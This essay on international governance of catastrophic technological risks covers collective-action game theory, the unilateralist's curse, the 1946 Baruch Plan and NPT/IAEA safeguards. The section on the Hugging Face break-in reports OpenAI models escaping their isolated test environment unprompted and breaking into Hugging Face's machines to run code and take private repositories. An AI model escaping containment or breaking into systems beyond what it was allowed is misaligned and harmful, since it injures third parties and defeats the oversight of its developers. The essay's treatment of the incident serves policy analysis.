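# Leadership and international cooperation in governing catastrophic technological risks

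## The case for international decisions on catastrophic technological risks

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology, through accident, misuse or loss of control, causes harm large enough to threaten many countries at once. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Governments have tried to manage such dangers jointly since 1946, when the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy. They have since used treaties, inspectorates, technical committees and summit declarations, with very uneven results. Many people who study the subject think the present arrangements are too weak and call for new international institutions, meaning standing bodies or sets of rules through which states decide, monitor or enforce something together. They often also claim that political leaders determine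 whether such institutions are created.

The threshold for a catastrophe is a matter of convention. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of global governance arrangements written in 2019, sets the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets it at the loss of 15 percent of the population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. No technological accident has come near either threshold, so anyone assessing these risks has to rely on smaller events and models.

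Asteroids and super-volcanoes could kill as many people as technological catastrophes, but nobody chooses to create those risks. People build weapons, release organisms and train AI systems because they expect to gain from doing so, and preventing the harm means persuading or compelling them to give something up. The boundary between natural and technological risks is not sharp, and Rhodes and Kemp point to drug-resistant microbes as a natural threat driven by human action.

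A risk is merely national if its damage stays mostly inside the country that takes it. When a dam fails, for example, the people downstream usually live under the government that licensed it. By contrast, fallout from the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954 poisoned the inhabitants of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom recounts that the bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and 8 at most, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute nothing.

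### The Hugging Face break-in

A small recent case involves AI. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with their safeguards reduced. Without being told to, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July and disclosed this publicly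 the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not see the wider significance, and outsiders had no way of seeing it.

The damage fell far short of any threshold for catastrophe, and both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so the case is not clearly international. But it resembles Castle Bravo in that one organisation chose the test and the level of precaution, and others who had no say bore the consequences. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If that is right, better precautions at one company will not protect Hugging Face from other companies' models.

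### Why countries hold back too little

Economists would call this a collective action problem, because everyone would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving it to others. For example, ten countries might each be deciding whether to hold back from a dangerous technology. A country that holds back gives up 3 units of income or military advantage, and its restraint spares every country, itself included, a loss of 1. Holding back therefore leaves it 2 worse off, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten hold back, each gives up 3, avoids losses of 10, and ends up 7 better off than if none had.

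Even after countries agree, each still has a reason to break the agreement. If nine countries comply and one does not, the nine gain 6 each, while the free rider gains 9 instead of the 7 it would gain by complying. The nine can hardly threaten to end the agreement in response, since they would lose their own gains. Such a threat is believable only in a small group. Four countries that restrain themselves gain 1 each. If one leaves, the other three gain nothing by continuing, so they may as well stop, and the country that left loses its gain too. A voluntary agreement can therefore hold at four members. The six countries outside it gain 4 each, and the world as a whole gains 28 instead of the 70 available. A penalty of more than 2 on every country that refuses would make joining the better choice, and trade restrictions played a similar role in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

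The threat of disaster can make cooperation easier. Suppose every country will lose 15 in a disaster unless all ten hold back. If the other nine hold back, the tenth gains 7 by joining them and loses 6 by refusing, so it joins. The economist Scott Barrett (2013), writing on climate treaties, found that treaties coordinate countries easily when the threshold for catastrophe is certain and the benefits of avoiding catastrophe are high relative to the costs. When the net benefits are lower, treaties typically fail.

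Uncertainty about the threshold can remove this incentive to hold back. Suppose the number of countries that must hold back is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. One more country's restraint then cuts the chance of disaster by only a tenth, which is worth 1.5 to that country. Adding the original benefit of 1 gives 2.5, which is less than the 3 it loses by holding back. All ten countries therefore refuse, and the disaster is certain. Governments are in a similar position with AI, because experts disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous and how close they are.

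### Total effort, the least careful actor and the single best effort

How much cooperation a danger calls for also depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed categories for this in the early 1980s, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond has summarised, and Barrett later applied similar ones to relations between states. If nine countries make an effort of 9 out of 10 and one makes an effort of 2, the total is 83 out of 100, the weakest effort is 2 and the best is 9. Which figure matters depends on the problem.

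Limiting greenhouse gases depends on the total effort of all countries, while eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest effort by any country. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an essay from the research institute Resources for the Future, notes that the last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and that the disease would still exist if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around them. Protection from an asteroid depends on the best single effort, since one successful deflection saves everyone. The essay argues that a single country would have reason to pay for that without international cooperation.

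Preventing a technological catastrophe mostly depends on the least careful actor. One badly run laboratory can release a pathogen that every other laboratory has contained. A defence such as a vaccine or a method for detecting intruders, however, can serve every country if the one that develops it shares it. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, classes nuclear non-proliferation separately, as mutual restraint, because it depends on countries not doing something that many have strong reasons to do.

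### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even among actors who all want the common good. Each actor can take a step that would affect everyone, and each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, it still happens as soon as one actor overestimates its value enough to go ahead, even when the group's average estimate is correctly negative.

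If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For ten actors with a 10 percent chance each, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, and for twenty it is 88 percent. If ten governments relied on the same advice and made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10 percent. Real governments presumably fall somewhere in between.

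Nuclear history offers a possible example. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could feed an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. Other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out he told colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. It is still debatable whether his disclosure did more harm than good, as is typical of such cases.

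Vetoes create the reverse problem, because a single member can block a good decision. If ten states must all approve a beneficial treaty, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Majority voting guards against both problems. On the same assumptions, the chance that six or more of the ten states err is about one in 7,000.

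That is a strong argument for deciding by vote, but it does not settle who should vote. If only states able to build the technology take part, the electorate is biased in favour of it, because states that thought it a bad idea never developed the ability. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three capable actors are in favour, while nearly all of the millions of people affected are against. They leave open who should vote.

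### What an international body can do

International bodies that exist, or that somebody has proposed, do some mixture of six things:

- They pool science, so that governments work from shared estimates and fewer of them go ahead on a private misjudgement.
- They set standards, which matter most where safety depends on the least careful actor.
- They verify, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.
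- They decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead, by vote or through an office to which states have given that power.
- They enforce, by making refusal or cheating cost more than it gains. In the ten-country example the penalty has to exceed 2.
- They share benefits, such as money or peaceful uses of the technology, with countries that hold back or cannot afford the precautions.

Few bodies do all six. Much depends on the legal form that states choose. A treaty is a legally binding agreement. For most important treaties, a state must not only sign but also ratify, which means formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in its legislature. The treaty usually takes effect only once a stated number of countries have ratified it.

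A treaty can be binding without being enforced. About ten years after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Canada's emissions were more than 30 percent above its limit, the United States had not joined, and China had joined but was not required to cut its emissions. Resources concludes that a treaty must attract wide participation, give its members reasons to comply, and demand enough to make a difference. The essay argues that Kyoto did none of these, and that fixing one failure would have achieved little without fixing the others.

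Leaders who want something quicker than a treaty can sign a compact or declaration. This is a non-binding political commitment, so a later government can legally drop it. Standard-setting bodies write common rules that their members then put into national law, usually without a treaty. This avoids the wait for ratification, but members can still apply the rules loosely.

### The argument step by step

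The argument for new institutions then runs like this:

1. Some technologies can do catastrophic harm far outside the country that develops or uses them.
2. A country that counts only its own gains and losses will take more of this risk than is good for everyone, and even well-meaning countries that decide separately will sometimes go ahead wrongly.
3. National law cannot cure this, because it binds only at home and safety often depends on the least careful country.
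4. Countries therefore need to make some decisions in common, with means of checking and enforcing them.
5. Existing institutions mostly lack those powers.
6. New ones take years or decades to build, and the warning may be much shorter, so the work has to begin before the danger is plain to all.

Bostrom discusses the sixth point at most length. Governments need time to explain why an arrangement is necessary, to negotiate it and to set it up, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. His evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and by Bostrom's estimate getting rid of all or most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom accepts that a greater danger might have produced a greater will to act, but considers this "rather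 shaky ground" for optimism.

The move from the third step to the fourth is easier to dispute. Countries may not need a body that decides for them if they can change one another's incentives, as with the trade penalty in the ten-country example. Such a body would also be difficult to set up, because an institution that makes everyone safer also benefits non-members, so countries have a reason to let others create it. A partial answer is that a country that would lose 2 by restraining itself alone gains 7 from an arrangement that binds all ten, so it has good reason to accept compulsion if the others do too. But if the arrangement starts only when all ten have joined, each can veto it. The claim about political leaders therefore matters to the argument, because somebody has to persuade the reluctant countries.

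### Whether national law and existing bodies suffice

Sceptics can point to the Hugging Face case. The two companies investigated together, OpenAI tightened its controls, and no international body took part. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He called for openness and wide access to AI for defenders. The safeguards on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's own attempt to analyse the attack, so it had to use a freely downloadable model instead. Rules that only careful actors follow can hamper defence without stopping attackers.

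National measures can also help considerably. Bostrom himself suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Funders and regulators can slow dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones without asking any other country.

Advocates of international decisions reply that such measures work only within a country's borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if scientists all obey their own national laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears among nations, and the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the likeliest to permit it. They imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. If nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, the temperature falls for all of them.

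In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp found that international law on nuclear weapons and climate change usually lacked clear means of enforcement, that no international law covered the development of AI with human-level abilities, and that no central body had the power to coordinate responses. AI diplomacy has grown since, but the broader problems remained in 2026, when Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape described political gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding in *A system under stress*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation, which campaigns for stronger global governance. They note that the world has a coordinated response for any asteroid with more than a one percent chance of hitting the Earth, but nothing comparable for the possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents, which they consider far more probable.

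This is good evidence that existing institutions are weak, but poorer evidence that new ones would be stronger, because the same governments would design them and would be just as reluctant to be overruled. Governments could instead reform the existing bodies. For AI, there is also a dispute over whether to have one new body or many overlapping ones.

### Whether a strong world body would be a danger itself

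Bostrom makes the most demanding case for strong global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, a technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing grave harm, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that some people would choose destruction. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

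His remedies depend on the kind of danger. Where states have strong incentives to strike first or to pollute, he wants global governance that can restrain them. Where individuals could cause mass destruction with common materials, he argues that only near-total surveillance would be enough, and he describes a world in which everyone wears a device that streams sound and video to monitoring centres. He estimates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

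Bostrom himself raises the main objection, that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no rival system would be left to show a better way. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards scenarios in which small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance.

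History also gives some support to people who act without permission. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what now counts as progress began with dissidents their contemporaries opposed, and that a rule of deferring to the majority would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues argue, however, that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess independence.

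Defenders of a strong body can reply that its powers need not be general. Bostrom's argument supports only the capacity to settle disputes in which failure would mean devastation, and a body that licensed a few hazardous activities would not need to watch private citizens. This is a fair answer to the fear of universal surveillance, but it is less reassuring about who would hold the power, because Bostrom allows that a single dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would also satisfy his hypothesis. He does not say whether the gain in safety outweighs the danger of abuse.

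The unilateralist's curse also applies to decisions by states. If ten states decide independently whether to go ahead with a technology, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 65 percent. A single, equally fallible international body would reduce the chance to 10 percent, but if it were wrong, no state would have the authority to hold back. Vetoes and a right to withdraw would protect members from a body that misused its position, but would also restore each state's freedom to refuse or to go ahead alone.

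## The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international ownership of atomic energy

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to research on explosives. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union offered a rival plan five days later, and the two governments never agreed. Some writers blame the leaders, while others think the two countries' interests were too far apart for any leader to reconcile.

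### The scientists' campaign

Scientists raised the problem of controlling atomic energy before governments did. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws mainly on the work of historians, reports that Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk.

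After Hiroshima, many veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, formed campaign groups. About thirty went to Washington in late 1945 to lobby, and others gave interviews, radio talks and lectures. They argued that there was no "atomic secret" to keep, because the basic science was public and other industrial countries could work out the rest. They had limited success. In surveys in September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret, although 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long.

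American scientists were also involved in a domestic fight over whether the military or civilians should run the country's atomic programme. It ended in August 1946 with a law that created the Atomic Energy Commission. The historian Barton Bernstein found that the scientists gave far more energy to this fight in 1946 than to examining the plans for international control.

Scientists had the most influence on policy through J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control of atomic energy, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee chose five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power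 corporation. Oppenheimer, one of the five, taught the others the physics and drafted most of their report.

### Why inspection alone would fail

In March 1946 Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) presented *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They had begun by asking how inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic bombs, but unanimously concluded that a ban relying on inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

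Their main reason was that peaceful and military work share most of the same steps. A country mines uranium, then either separates out the rare form, uranium-235, or makes plutonium in a reactor. Both materials can fuel a power station or a bomb. An inspector who finds a reactor making plutonium still has to find out what the government intends to do with the plutonium, and the government can change its mind.

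Inspection also posed severe practical difficulties. To guard against theft from a single separation plant under national management, the consultants expected to need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want a job of policing and auditing, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Constant checks would also imply bad faith, and a government that distrusted its neighbours would have a motive to start its own secret programme.

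### Ownership by an international authority

As an alternative, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so a body that controlled the world's uranium would control the first step towards any bomb. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, under licence.

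This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also attract better staff, because it would build reactors and do research as well as police others.

Under international ownership, a government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory and use them to make a bomb. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that the others could respond if one did this. A seizure would give them a clear warning and some time to act. Baruch later estimated that a country might make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

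The line between safe and dangerous work was less secure than the consultants hoped. They would have let countries run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs. They acknowledged that a country could remove the additive, but thought it might need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, soon objected. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release of 9 April, announced that Groves had assembled leading scientists to review the question. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experience has not supported the idea of denaturing. The consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to be an international monopoly, and without denaturing the share would presumably have been much larger.

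### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Truman allowed him to reshape the policy. Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but left open who would run the mines, a change that Zaidi and Dafoe read as a concession to private industry.

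Baruch's biggest addition was punishment for violators. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment." Offences would include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto in such cases so that no great power could use it to escape punishment.

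Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishment for violations followed logically from the consultants' scheme, because a warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. But several Americans thought the veto was a poor issue to fight over. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, and a veto could not stop them. Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

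Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full technical knowledge only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey of Soviet uranium among Baruch's changes, but the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Acheson's committee had also pointed out that the report's plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

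The consultants had deliberately left the timetable to negotiators. They thought the timetable might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

### Who should give up what first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko (1946), replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy. It reversed the order of the American plan by having states ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and check compliance. Each state would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain.

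Other delegates doubted that a ban would hold without controls. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July, describes the Dutch delegate listing earlier bans that had failed and noting that the major powers still researched gas and bacterial weapons after the 1925 protocol. At the end of July, Gromyko said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but insisted that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. A permanent member could have vetoed any sanction against itself.

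Under the sequence the Soviet Union proposed, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. American soldiers were going home in large numbers while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the bomb was meant to offset the Soviet advantage in troops. The US Energy Department's history, published by its information office OSTI, gives this as the reason for the American refusal.

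Under the sequence of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. In an extract from the letter published by History Matters, Wallace listed what other countries could see the United States doing meanwhile, including testing atomic bombs at Bikini, continuing to produce bombs and seeking air bases around half the globe.

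Baruch proposed to move by stages, a common way of dealing with this kind of distrust. But the first stages would require little of the United States, and it could stop after any of them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The consultants had presented it to American readers as a merit of their plan, because the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons if the effort collapsed during the transition. That prospect reassured Washington, but Moscow had reason to fear it.

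Smaller steps might have helped if the two sides had been trading similar things, but the United States could build new bombs if a deal failed, while the Soviet Union could not make its mines and factories secret again. Some American concessions were equally hard to reverse. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first release of information might cut a year from a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb program. The Americans were also hiding how few bombs they had. In January 1946 military planners assumed an arsenal of 196, when the real number was about seven.

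Zaidi and Dafoe consider this a general obstacle to arms control. Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much that it endangers the other. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied the United States without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

### The vote and its aftermath

On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a news dispatch of that day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again demanded an early treaty banning atomic weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a treaty on control. When Truman (1947) accepted Baruch's resignation, he called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal".

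The Baruch Plan was a diplomatic success with no practical effect. The UN Atomic Energy Commission could only make recommendations, and the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the commission's second report, in September 1947, led to no decision. Its third, in May 1948, recorded a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

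Governments later built an inspection system under the International Atomic Energy Agency but left the dangerous plants in national hands, the arrangement that the consultants had rejected. Some researchers have revived the idea of international ownership for AI, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, finds that most draw cautionary lessons from 1946.

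### Whether better leaders could have reached agreement

In a 1996 essay, reposted as Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), the foreign-policy writer James Chace argued that an agreement had been possible. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union might well have checked the spread of nuclear weapons if Washington had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. In his September 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson warned of a secret arms race. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was a willing partner when it did.

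There is plenty of evidence of poor leadership. Truman gave Baruch the power to make policy over the heads of officials and scientists who knew the subject better, and soon regretted it. Baruch chose advisers with little knowledge of atomic matters and wanted public credit. Truman had already shut out Oppenheimer, whom he called a "cry-baby scientist" after one awkward meeting. Stimson's alternative was incomplete, since it amounted to a promise among the great powers not to use atomic energy for war, without safeguards or penalties.

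In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that show more flexibility than the Soviet position in June had suggested. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov proposed calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. But these bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

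Holloway cautions that this careful diplomacy does not mean either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko, who had little freedom to depart from Stalin's instructions, said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

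Truman's position was not much more promising. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he refused to eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Many American officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic power or a substitute for a large army. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking probably would not have produced one.

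That is the better-supported view of the 1946 negotiations, but it is less certain for the period before Hiroshima. The cables date from the last months of 1946, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered the early approach that Bohr wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Gromyko's recollection is suggestive, but it is a participant's memory from long after the event.

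Leadership and conflicting interests partly overlap as explanations. Stalin largely determined Soviet atomic policy alone, and one historian has speculated that if he had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. The two countries' interests did conflict, but how much the Soviet Union would risk for an agreement was partly Stalin's decision. Truman did not have the same freedom, since any treaty would have needed the Senate's consent.

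## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments tried to stop anyone from using national nuclear plants to build bombs. Their main instruments have been the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects those states' nuclear material. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957, after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a body to spread peaceful atomic technology. Nuclear technology has had international inspectors for longer than any other dangerous technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

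### The bargain

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, it has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to work towards disarmament. Non-nuclear members also gain from one another's restraint, which BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* calls a collective-security logic. Brazil, for example, has less reason to build a bomb if Argentina has given up the option.

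The treaty defines the nuclear-weapon states' obligations much less precisely than those of the other states. The nuclear-weapon states "undertake to pursue negotiations" on ending the arms race (quoted in ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, 2026), but they accepted no deadline, and no inspector checks whether they are negotiating. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested Castle Bravo, tried to bring the question before the International Court of Justice in 2014, but the court dismissed the cases without ruling on the substance.

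A country can stay out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel have done. A member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### Ireland's campaign and the superpowers' draft

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, first proposed the idea to the UN General Assembly in 1958. He withdrew his draft resolution after many countries abstained, but introduced new versions in the following years. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not acquire them.

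The superpowers took another six years to turn the resolution into a treaty, largely because of West Germany. The United States was considering a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several allies, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that let West Germany share control of nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967, leaving the article on inspections blank until they agreed on it in January 1968. Meanwhile, Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for stronger wording on peaceful technology and disarmament talks, and got some of what they wanted.

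*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. This explains much of the contrast with 1946, when the United States was asking the Soviet Union to forgo a bomb it did not yet have. In 1968, neither superpower had to give up anything. Aiken could not have created the superpowers' common interest, but he supplied a workable formula before they were ready to use it.

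### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with each non-nuclear member declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then compare the facilities' designs with the actual buildings.

The operators then keep accounts. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If a physical count finds only 518, inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kilograms. A very large plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent could lose track of 80 kilograms.

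Seals and cameras fill some of this gap. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record movements in storerooms. During inspections, inspectors check the records, count items and measure a random sample. If a government had secretly emptied 10 of 200 containers, inspectors who opened 50 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

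The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, and on an estimate of how long the country would need to turn that material into a weapon. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium would take days or weeks to turn into a weapon, so inspectors aim to check them about once a month. Used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and they aim to check it every three months. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power stations, would take up to a year, and they aim to check it once a year.

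If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the agency's director general, currently Rafael Grossi, reports it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by majority vote, and no state has a veto. It can then report the country to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and these are subject to the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

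### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites during the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting for years. They had missed it because in practice they checked only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared. In July 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iraq in breach of its obligations.

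The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, approved by its Board in 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, centrifuge manufacture and fuel research. It must usually admit inspectors to more locations at 24 hours' notice, where they may take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

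Accounting worked better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's chemical analysis indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused inspectors' request to see two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance, but the Security Council only urged it to cooperate. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the programme until late 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council responded to the test with its first broad sanctions, thirteen years after the Board's finding.

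### Iran after two wars

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council responded with a series of sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that a nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in 2015 and that they returned in 2025 after talks to restore the deal failed.

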